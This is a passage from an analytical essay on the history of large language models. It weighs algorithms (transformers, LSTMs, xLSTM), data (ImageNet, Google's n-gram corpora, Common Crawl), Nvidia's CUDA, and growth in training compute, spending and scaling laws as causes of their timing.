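| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | Recurrent translation system of 2014 | Translation results |
| *Rethinking LLM Advancement* | 20 to 50 | Groups of convolutional networks | Translation results |

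The rows use different measures of compute. Vaswani and colleagues calculated their totals from running time. Eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s for three and a half days give 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This method counts a chip's full capacity even when half of it is idle, so the figures include the benefit of parallel processing. Gundlach and colleagues counted the operations in the training program, and Ho and colleagues used C = 6ND. Their estimates leave out idle time, so they understate what the transformer saved in practice.

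### A transformer on the hardware of 2007

An innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may fail to recognise such an idea until they have tested it with a lot of computing power. This suggests that someone who had thought of the transformer in 2007 might have tried it, seen little benefit and given up.

The fitted curves support only part of this argument. A GTX 280 from 2008, running at a third of its peak speed, performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 13 hours. With that much compute, the curves give a loss of 4.7 for the transformer and 5.3 for the LSTM, a difference that a careful researcher would have noticed. But both *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and Ho and colleagues cite work on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, so the size of the transformer's early advantage is uncertain and may depend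 on the task.

A model based on word counts would have been harder for the transformer to beat. At about 0.7 words per token, the transformer's loss of 4.7 per token is about 6.7 per word, while the 5-gram model of 2013 had a loss of 4.2 per word. Two months of training on the same card would reduce the transformer's loss to about 5.3 per word. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and the two-month figure is extrapolated, but the transformer would probably have lost to the 5-gram model, which needed no GPU.

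The transformer would also have been hard to train without the methods published from 2014 to 2016. A researcher who tried might have blamed the poor results on attention.

### Whether the transformer was necessary

Without the transformer, developers could have compensated by buying more computing power. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, matching a 7.2-fold gain would have taken about 1.4 years, and matching a 77-fold gain about three. If the fitted curves held up to GPT-3's training compute, the gain would be around 900-fold, which would have taken almost five years to match. That last estimate deserves little confidence, because GPT-3 used three million times as much training compute as the largest LSTM in the experiment. All three estimates assume that nobody would have improved the LSTM in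 the meantime.

Later work shows how much recurrent networks could still be improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a recent recurrent design, in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. The study used about as much compute as training GPT-3.

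xLSTM avoids the T successive steps during training by changing how the state depends on its past. In the ordinary recurrent network, the previous state goes through the tanh function at every step, so the program can't skip ahead. In a simplified version of the newer kind,

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t

where a_t and u_t depend only on token t. Starting from zero, the state after three tokens is

h₃ = a₃a₂u₁ + a₃u₂ + u₃

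The GPU can calculate every a and u at once and then combine them, without waiting for h₁ and h₂. The amount of computation grows in proportion to T instead of T². Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM did better because combining positions takes less computation, which allows a larger model within the same computing budget.

The comparison has limits. The developers of xLSTM ran it, and they measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Their standard text length of 8,192 tokens, four times GPT-3's, makes attention take relatively more computation. They also mention two studies from 2024 with less one-sided results. In one, designs whose computation grows in proportion to T matched transformers, and in the other, mixtures of the two kinds beat transformers.

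Even so, attention does not seem to have been the only route to large language models. A design had to process all positions of a training text in parallel and keep improving as it grew, and the transformer was the first to do both well enough for developers to scale it up. But xLSTM differs from a 2012 LSTM in more than the chip it runs on. It alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of small network that the transformer applies at each position, and it relies on training methods that researchers refined on transformers.

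## Data for images and for text

A lack of data partly explains the delay for images, because the labelled photographs that AlexNet needed did not exist before 2009. For text, the billion-parameter LSTM of 2016 was trained on 0.8 billion words and GPT-3 on about 260 times as many, but Google was already training language models in 2007 on several times as much text as GPT-3.

### Building ImageNet

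To learn the names of objects, a network needs photographs that someone has labelled. Unlabelled photographs were plentiful. The photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion photographs when Deng, Dong and colleagues published *ImageNet* in 2009. But the labelled collections that most researchers used had only thousands or tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li had built one of them, Caltech 101, by checking 9,000 images herself over a few months.

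Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and set out to collect images of every common kind of object. According to Understanding AI, she took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 categories. Her team searched the web for each category, using synonyms and translations, and collected more than 10,000 candidate images for a typical one. Only about one search result in ten showed the right object, so people had to check every image.

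Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give their original estimate of the work. They assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600,000,000 seconds

That would take one person 19 years of nonstop work (Understanding AI gives "more than 18"), or 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. Li had planned to hire students, but Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

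Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition and marked the ones that showed the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, then used the results to decide how many votes the other images needed. Two votes in favour made it 97% certain that an image showed a cat, but only 83% certain that it showed a Burmese cat. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

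ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 2009 and eventually 14 million. Colleagues of Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, doubted that the algorithms of the time could benefit from so many. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far", and a 2009 computer vision conference gave her team a poster instead of a talk.

AlexNet needed only 1.2 million of these images. If one candidate in ten is right, collecting that many means checking 12 million, which at Li and Deng's rates takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Two images per second is very fast, but at a tenth of that speed the job would take 25 years of such work, which a large company could have paid for. Once search engines had indexed enough photographs, the collection mainly needed someone who thought it worth making.

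### Old and new methods on ImageNet

From 2010, Li's team ran the yearly contest that AlexNet later won. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the results, which all came from training sets of about the same size.

| Year | Entry | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
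| 2012 | Runner-up | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, contest data only | Deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner | Deep networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner | Deep network | 6.7% |

The older programs used rules written by programmers to summarise the edges and textures in each image, and a simple classifier, usually a support vector machine, learned to sort the summaries. Groups using this approach had more than a million labelled photographs for three years and made little progress, so the data was clearly not enough. After the 2011 contest, Li started to wonder whether the critics had been right.

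A network as large as AlexNet needed a large dataset, since extra parameters had barely helped on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But once researchers had a million images, adding more helped much less than improving the networks. Training part of AlexNet's winning entry on the full ImageNet collection, more than ten times the size of the contest set, cut its error rate from 16.4% to 15.3%. Outside data cut the 2013 winner's error rate from 11.7% to 11.2%. By 2017, new designs trained with much more computing had cut the winning error rate to 2.25%.

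*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits the contest rather than the dataset, because everyone trained on the same images and took the same test. The 2013 entries support this view. The vast majority used deep convolutional networks, so AlexNet's clear result had persuaded most of the field within a year. The contest does not explain why nobody entered such a network in 2010 or 2011, when GPU programs for training them already existed.

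### Two trillion tokens at Google

Translation programs of the 2000s combined two models. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. Estimating it required documents that people had already translated, such as United Nations proceedings. The first factor is the probability of the English sentence itself. It came from a language model, which could be trained on any English text, and Google could get that text from the web.

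*All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that Google had processed 1.02 trillion words from public web pages. It said that other models were usually trained on a few billion words at most. Google published the counts of word sequences on six DVDs, including all 1.2 billion five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times, but it did not publish the text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

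These were n-gram models, which calculate the probability of a word w after a context c from two counts:

P(w | c) = (number of times w follows c) / (number of times c appears)

In Google's published counts, "serve as the" is followed by "initial" 5,331 times, by "inspiration" 1,390 times and by "incoming" 92 times, so the model makes "initial" 58 times as probable as "incoming". For a word that never follows "serve as the", the model falls back on the shorter context "as the". Brants and colleagues used a very simple version of this, which they called Stupid Backoff. It multiplies the frequency from the shorter context by a fixed factor, such as 0.4, and skips the calculations that would make the probabilities add up to 1.

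Counting word sequences takes little compute. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* gives training times for several methods on the same 0.8 billion words.

| Model | CPU-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Stupid Backoff | 80 | 87.9 |
| 5-gram, best method | 300 | 67.6 |
| Largest recurrent network, with 9-gram features | 5,760 | 51.3 |

The times depend on how well each group wrote its program. Even so, a company with a fixed number of processors could count about 70 times as much text as it could train the recurrent network on. Counting was a sensible choice for Google, which had the text.

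### The limits of counting

More text did improve n-gram models. In 2014, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen trained one on 975 billion English words and punctuation marks (*N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*). Its perplexity on news articles was 58, compared with 93 for a combination of the smaller collections that translation researchers normally used. Adding a model trained on 50 million lines of web text to an English-to-Spanish translation system raised its BLEU score by 0.5 points on one test. A model trained on 1.3 billion lines, 26 times as much text, raised it by 1.9 points.

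The gains come slowly because most long sequences of words are new. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ sequences of five words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those anyone has written. The collection of 975 billion words contained 264 billion different five-word sequences, so each appeared fewer than four times on average. Larger collections also contain new words, which increases the number of possible sequences, as *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out.

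Longer sequences don't solve the problem. *Using Google as Language Model* (2006) tested word-sequence counts from Google on a short English text. Going from one-word to two-word sequences cut the loss from 13.7 to 9.3 bits per word. Four-word sequences brought it to 8.58, and six-word sequences only to 8.53.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the length limit on n-grams. Its program finds the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that also appears in the training data, then counts which tokens came next there. With 360 billion tokens of training text, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was over 75%. But the median match was only six tokens. Longer stretches typically appeared nowhere in the training data, and a program that only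 counts can learn nothing from the text before the match.

If a text has just ten plausible continuations at each token, finding a match one token longer takes about ten times as much text. Extending the match from 6 tokens to 20 takes about 10¹⁴ times as much, which no plausible growth of the web could have supplied.

A neural network learns which words are alike, so it can use a context it has never seen. Two papers using the benchmark of 0.8 billion words show the difference this makes. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reported that lengthening the sequences from five words to eight lowered the perplexity of the best count-based model from 67.6 to 62.9. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reported that an LSTM limited to five-word sequences had a perplexity of 70, slightly worse than the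 count-based model at that length. The LSTM's perplexity fell to 54 with nine words and 49 with thirteen, so its whole advantage came from the longer context.

### Text as its own label

People had to label every picture in ImageNet. Training a model to predict the next word requires no such labels, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. A collection of 30 billion tokens therefore provides 30 billion training examples. One person labelling two examples per second, working nonstop, would need about 475 years to produce that many by hand.

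Language models were trained on raw text well before 2018. MIT FutureTech traces the prediction of English from the preceding words to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, and Google's n-gram models also predicted words this way. The translation systems of the 2000s used a language model only to judge which candidate sentence sounded most like English, and learned the task itself from translated documents. That changed around 2018 with GPT-1 and then GPT-2, which learned most of what they needed for a task from raw text, with little or no labelled data.

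OpenAI collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. That is about 7 billion words, or 10 billion tokens, at the average of 5.8 bytes per word in the collection of Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen. Google had counted around a hundred times as much thirteen years earlier.

### Who had enough text in 2005 and 2010

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, then needs

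20 × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10¹⁰ tokens

or 30 billion. The corrected scaling law gives a similar answer for this size, 33 billion. The rule describes the best use of computing and is not a minimum, so a model with less text still works, only less well. The corrected law predicts these losses for 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Predicted loss | Comparable collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.19 | The benchmark of 2013 |
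| 4.3 billion | 2.75 | Three billion words, large for researchers outside Google in 2006 |
| 10 billion | 2.59 | GPT-2's web text |
| 30 billion | 2.43 | 20 tokens per parameter |
| 300 billion | 2.26 | GPT-3's training text |

Google had enough text in 2005 to train a model like GPT-3. Its translation system of that year used more than 1.8 trillion word tokens, according to Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. Much of that text was repeated. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen removed about 80% of their English web text because it consisted of duplicate lines, such as "Privacy Policy" and "Add to". If the same share of Google's text was duplicated, 360 billion words remained, or over 500 billion GPT-3 tokens, which is still more than GPT-3 was trained on.

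Outsiders could not download such a collection in 2005, so they would have had to gather the text themselves. Google's DVDs were no substitute because five-word fragments don't show how a paragraph fits together. Thirty billion tokens are about 21 billion words, or 120 gigabytes, which fits on 26 ordinary DVDs. The crawls that Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen used yielded about 120 distinct English words per page, so a crawler would have had to fetch roughly 175 million pages, which takes 20 days at 100 pages per second. A university group could have done this in 2005 if it had seen a reason to, though cleaning the text would have taken longer.

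In 2010 outsiders were only slightly better off. Microsoft began letting researchers query its language model over the internet that year, but one early translation experiment sent so many queries that the service crashed several times. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to make web pages available to everyone, had been collecting pages since 2008 but did not open its archive to the public until 2011. From then on, anyone could download enough text for free. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) calls Common Crawl one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since GPT-3.

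After CUDA's release, text was never the main obstacle to training a model of GPT-2's size. Training one on 30 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 500 times as much as AlexNet took. Google had no method for using that much computation to produce a better model.

### The argument that datasets set the pace

In 2016, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms* that datasets, not algorithms, might be the main limit on progress towards human-level AI. He looked up how old the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances were at the time.

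| Advance | Age of algorithm, years | Age of dataset, years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Chess, Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| The quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Image recognition, GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Atari games, DeepMind, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

If an advance follows soon after the dataset and long after the algorithm, the lack of a dataset was probably what delayed it. Wissner-Gross thought the right algorithms were often already published but unused. Li and Deng quoted him approvingly in 2017.

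Six successes are a small sample, and the list omits datasets that produced no success for years. The dates also depend on what counts as the data and the algorithm. GoogLeNet's algorithm is 25 years old only if it means convolutional networks in general. GoogLeNet also relied on ReLU and dropout, which were two to four years old. Large language models can fit the usual pattern or reverse it. If GPT-2's data is dated to Google's text of 2005 and its algorithm to the transformer of 2017, GPT-2 came 14 years after its data and two years after its algorithm, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the data is instead GPT-2's own collection and the algorithm is the neural language model of 2003, the data was new and the algorithm was 16 years old. The table also omits hardware. Each system ran on recent computers, so the same reasoning would make hardware a limiting factor too.

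Jack Morris made a bolder version of the argument in a 2025 essay that Freethink republished as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He matched each of four breakthroughs with a new source of data: AlexNet with ImageNet, the transformer with internet text, training on human feedback with people's judgements of answers, and reasoning models with programs that check whether an answer is correct. On this view, the choice of network matters much less than the data it is trained on. The good results of xLSTM, which was trained on the same text as competing transformers, fit that view.

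But the four cases differ. Li's team created labels that had not existed before. Internet text had been around for years by 2017, when the transformer provided a new way to learn from a lot of it with the computers of the day. "Unlocking" that text was therefore as much an advance in methods and hardware as in data.

MIT FutureTech agrees that training data was necessary but treats it as a product of cheap computing. Web text exists because hundreds of millions of people could afford a computer and an internet connection, and digitising printed books takes character-recognition software, which improves with more computing. This is a good explanation of why nobody could have trained a large language model in the 1980s, when IBM's researchers had to make do with the digitised debates of the Canadian parliament. It is a much weaker explanation of the delay after 2005, when the text already existed.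 It also applies only partly to ImageNet. Cheap computers supplied the photographs and a way to reach the workers, but people still had to look at every image.

The supply of text may matter more for the largest models of 2026. With 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That is nine times what Google used in 2007, even before removing duplicates from Google's data.

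## Spending and the belief that scale would pay

By 2007 Google had more text than GPT-3 was later trained on, and it could afford almost any computer on the market. It used its text and computers to count word sequences. Until the mid-2010s hardly anyone spent much money on training neural networks, and Nvidia had trouble finding buyers for its chips outside gaming and graphics.

### CUDA's first years on the market

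Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put CUDA on every GeForce gaming card, including the millions whose owners would never use it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he explains that programmers write for machines that many people own, and Nvidia was already selling millions of gaming cards a year. By Huang's account, CUDA raised the cost of a card by half, and gamers would not pay extra for it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, had been 35%, so a card that sold for $100 would have cost $97.50 to make instead of $65. Huang says the decision consumed all of the company's gross profit and took a decade to pay off.

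Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* reports an operating profit of $836 million on revenue of $4.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2008, the first full one after the announcement. A company can't make an operating profit without a gross profit, so Huang's description can apply only to some products or to a later year.

In a New Yorker passage quoted by Understanding AI, Steven Witt wrote that Wall Street reacted to CUDA "with dismay" and that Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. Nvidia's accounts confirm the fall. In the year to January 2008, with CUDA already on sale, the shares rose 19%. Over the next twelve months, during the financial crisis, they lost 69%, while an index of American semiconductor companies lost 40% and the S&P 500 lost 39%. Nvidia also took a charge of $196 million that year for faulty laptop chips, and its sales fell 16%. Investors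 may well have disliked CUDA, but we can't tell from the share price how much, because these other problems also affected it. By January 2010 the shares had doubled from their level a year earlier.

CUDA brought in very little money directly. Nvidia sold Tesla cards for scientific computing, and insideHPC's *Nvidia Flexes Tesla Muscles* (2011) puts their revenue at about $10 million in fiscal 2009, or 0.3% of the company's sales. Revenue from the cards rose to $25 million the next year and passed $100 million the year after.

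Witt also wrote that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, but Nvidia's totals do not fit this. They stood at 150,000 in 2008, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA's Jen-Hsung Huang Shows Explosive Growth Of CUDA At GTC 2012* (2012), and at more than 700,000 by the end of 2010, according to insideHPC. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old* (2011) reports over a million by November 2011, and SlashGear over 1.5 million by May 2012. So people downloaded CUDA about 550,000 times in 2009 and 2010, and about 800,000 times in the next 17 months. Had downloads fallen every year from 2009, those 17 months could have added at most about 400,000. Nvidia had an interest in reporting large numbers, and one person may have downloaded several versions, but the evidence for a decline is weak.

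Most of these users were not training neural networks. Huang had hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration. The total reached 3 million in 2015, according to SlashGear's *Titan X Details* (2015). That is an increase of roughly 500,000 a year since 2012, no faster than before AlexNet.

### A field that few would fund

Understanding AI's history gives a first-hand account of a computer science course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, which left the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Fei-Fei Li, who was then working on ImageNet in the same building, later wrote that most people in her field thought of neural networks as museum pieces, "protected by velvet ropes."

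Nvidia did not see a market there either. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser with CUDA and got surprisingly good results. After presenting them at a conference, Hinton wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards. He asked for a free one, and the company refused.

AlexNet changed this within months. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely so that a larger firm would buy it and hire them, and Google paid $44 million for it. Anyone could buy the gaming cards used to train AlexNet, so Google was paying for the three researchers and their expertise. In 2013 Huang committed Nvidia's future to AI, according to The New Yorker's *The Chosen Chip* (2023). Bryan Catanzaro, then Nvidia's lead deep-learning researcher, still had doubts because AI had disappointed investors for decades.

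### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. The paper's detailed results separate a small group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015.

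| Period | Systems | Doubling time, months | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17 to 29 |
| 2010 to 2022, most models | 72 | 5.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest models | 16 | 9.9 | 8 to 17 |

A doubling every 20 months is close to Moore's law. Before 2010, researchers scaled up their models about as fast as computers improved, so their budgets hardly needed to grow.

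Training GPT-3 took over 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or a little more than 19 doublings. If training compute had doubled every 20 months, a model on GPT-3's scale would have arrived 32 years after AlexNet, in about 2044. At the faster rate, it would have arrived after nine years, in 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.

The first years of faster growth cost very little. AlexNet used fifty times the compute of the 2010 digit network but needed only one more gaming card. But the very large models of late 2015 used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. All of them came from large corporations, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that these companies' budgets made that scale possible.

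That third trend is the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose the models in it by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule, and say they are not confident in the distinction. The trend starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and compute estimates for that family of programs have changed a lot. A 2021 analysis put GPT-3 at 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a later version, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less.

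Growth has continued at about the same pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold) for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, that comes to a factor of about 10,000.

### What a training run costs

A laboratory can reuse the chips it buys for one model to train the next, so the price of the hardware overstates the cost of a single run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) count only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year because newer ones do more for the same money. At that rate, a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of the chips' value.

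Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million is the cost of what the training run used up, while the $800 million is closer to what the laboratory, or a cloud company renting out the machines, had to be willing to invest before the run could start.

Epoch AI lists estimates for individual models by the same method, in 2023 dollars.

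| Model | Published | Training compute, FLOP | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

Individual figures can be far off, especially for runs on Google's own chips, because outsiders have to guess what the chips cost to produce. For example, the same list gives $100,000 for DeepMind's StarCraft program and $4 million for OpenAI's Dota program, though the StarCraft program took more compute. But even if GPT-2's final run cost ten times the estimate, it cost less than a year's pay for one engineer. The list also estimates that Google spent about $200,000 on training its translation system in 2016. A shortage of money therefore can't explain why GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and not two years earlier. GPT-3 and its successors, however,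 needed someone to approve a large budget.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two similar models, Cottier and colleagues assume that total computing, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Research staff's pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost.

Training costs have grown faster than these researchers first found. They estimated growth of 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and expected the first billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. At that rate, costs would have risen from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $300 million by July 2025, but Grok 4, which xAI released that month, cost an estimated $500 million. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing, including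 running finished models, in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets

A model's training compute is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent, so it grows when hardware gets cheaper or spending rises. MIT FutureTech argues that cheaper hardware accounted for most of the growth over seventy years, but that higher spending became the main source in the last fourteen. This conclusion holds when checked, but the arithmetic behind it needs two corrections.

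The post prices a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at three dates. It would have cost about $9 × 10²¹ on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, $12 billion on the leading supercomputer of 2012, and $105 million today. The post describes the drop from 1946 to 2012 as 719 trillion-fold. Its own prices give

(9 × 10²¹) / (1.2 × 10¹⁰) = 7.5 × 10¹¹

or 750 billion-fold, so "trillion" must be a slip for "billion".

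The more serious problem is that the post's figures for investment growth, 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since, look like growth rates of training compute. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 20 months before 2010, which is 1.52-fold a year, and Epoch AI has measured recent compute growth at 4.2-fold a year. Spending could not have grown that fast. At 4.3-fold a year for fourteen years, a budget of $1,000, enough for a pair of gaming cards like AlexNet's, would have grown 740 million-fold, to about $740 billion for one model.

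If the two rates describe compute, dividing by the gain in hardware leaves the growth in spending.

| | 1946 to 2012 | 2012 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 420 billion-fold | 740 million-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 750 billion-fold | 114-fold |
| Spending per run | 0.6-fold | 6.5 million-fold |

Before 2012, cheaper hardware accounted for all of the growth in compute, and spending on a typical milestone system stayed roughly flat. Since then, compute has doubled about 29 times. Cheaper hardware accounts for 7 of those doublings and higher spending for the other 22 or 23 (77%).

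As a rough check, AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have cost about $60 at the post's price for 2012. $105 million is 1.75 million times that, somewhat less than the factor in the table but of the same order of magnitude. Epoch AI's current rates, which come from separate data, give nearly the same split. If compute grows fivefold a year and costs grow 3.5-fold, a dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and spending accounts for 78% of the doublings in compute.

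The 114-fold gain depends on using a government supercomputer as the starting point. Gaming cards were much cheaper for the speed they offered, so price-performance improved far less between them and modern datacentre chips. If the comparison started from the cards used to train AlexNet, the share due to spending would be even higher.

Epoch AI separates recent growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Laboratories achieved almost three quarters of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer. The rest came from faster chips, which cost more than slower ones.

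MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint, because no budget in 1946 could have bought a modern model. Going by the same figures, however, the main constraint since CUDA seems to have been low spending. Spending could rise a million-fold after 2012 only because it had been so low. Before then, hardly any laboratory had tried to spend even $60,000 on a training run, a thousand times AlexNet's $60. The rise can't go on for long, since MIT FutureTech calculates that at this rate a single training run would cost more than the world's yearly economic output by 2040.

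### What nobody knew in 2000

Dynomight offers an explanation for the million-fold increase in spending by comparing language models with the moon landing. When the United States decided in 1961 to put a person on the moon, engineers knew the physics and everyone could picture success, which was enough to justify a huge budget and a multi-year plan. In 2000, by contrast, researchers didn't know how to make language models much better, what a good one would cost, how long it would take, or how useful it would be.

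Doubts about success can determine whether a training run is worth funding. Suppose a run costs $2 million and success would be worth $100 million. A company that puts the chance of success at 1% expects a return of $1 million and should refuse. If new evidence raises the chance to 10%, the expected return rises to $10 million and the company should pay, even if the price of chips and the value of success stay the same.

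Without such evidence, Dynomight argues, progress comes in "little hops". Cheaper computing lets people try a somewhat larger model. A promising result attracts researchers and money, which produce new ideas and pay for the next attempt. Each hop therefore depends on the result of the last. The 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GPT-3 took nearly six tenfold steps in under eight years, or about 16 months per step. That is roughly the time it takes to run a project, publish it and persuade somebody to fund a bigger one.

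Most of the increase came in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Dynomight dates the change to around 2018, when "the fog of uncertainty started to lift."

To isolate the effect of knowledge, Dynomight's essay describes a scenario in which civilisation collapses and people slowly rebuild the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train one that generates useful text. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did, but calls the question debatable. Something similar happens whenever a laboratory demonstrates a new system. Its rivals learn that such a system can be built, and Dynomight says every such demonstration has sped up investment by everyone else.

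### Scaling laws and OpenAI's money

Scaling laws made part of the uncertainty measurable. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. In all four fields the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage, which was roughly 5% for language models. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not make it fall noticeably faster as the data grew.

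Kaplan and colleagues extended this in January 2020 from data to parameters and compute. When they chose the best model size for each budget, loss was proportional to

1/C^0.05

where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.71. A laboratory could therefore train a series of small models, draw a straight line through their losses on a graph with logarithmic axes, and read off the loss of a model it had not yet paid for. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, a run a thousand times smaller costs about $2,000. So for a few thousand dollars a company could find out roughly what loss $2 million would buy. GPT-3 itself was a test of the method, and its loss fell close to the line after Brown and colleagues had extended it a hundredfold.

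The forecast covered a model's loss but not whether the model could write a usable email, which an investor would want to know. The 2020 formula also had no term for the loss that remains even with perfect prediction, so it could not hold indefinitely.

The dates of OpenAI's funding suggest that demonstrations mattered at least as much. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company whose investors could earn a capped profit, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and by May 2020 it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. If these were V100s, the machine could have trained GPT-3 in about 11 days, since a single V100 would have needed 288 years.

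Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI, 500 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's final training run. It did so six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, so the published law can't have persuaded it. Most of that group worked at OpenAI, which may have shown Microsoft early results, and Hestness's work was already public, but GPT-2 was the most visible evidence for scaling.

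The connection is easier to trace in later years. Cottier and colleagues cite scaling laws as one reason better models require exponentially more computing, and so more money. They also quote Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now runs Anthropic, as expecting single training runs to cost close to a billion dollars in 2024. Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there are now four scaling laws, including ones for later stages of training and for the computing a model uses when it answers. He dismissed the fear that a shortage of text would end the first, though he has an interest in continued scaling because his company sells the chips. This evidence doesn't show how much less investors would have spent without the scaling laws, and ChatGPT's popularity soon gave them a more ordinary reason to spend.
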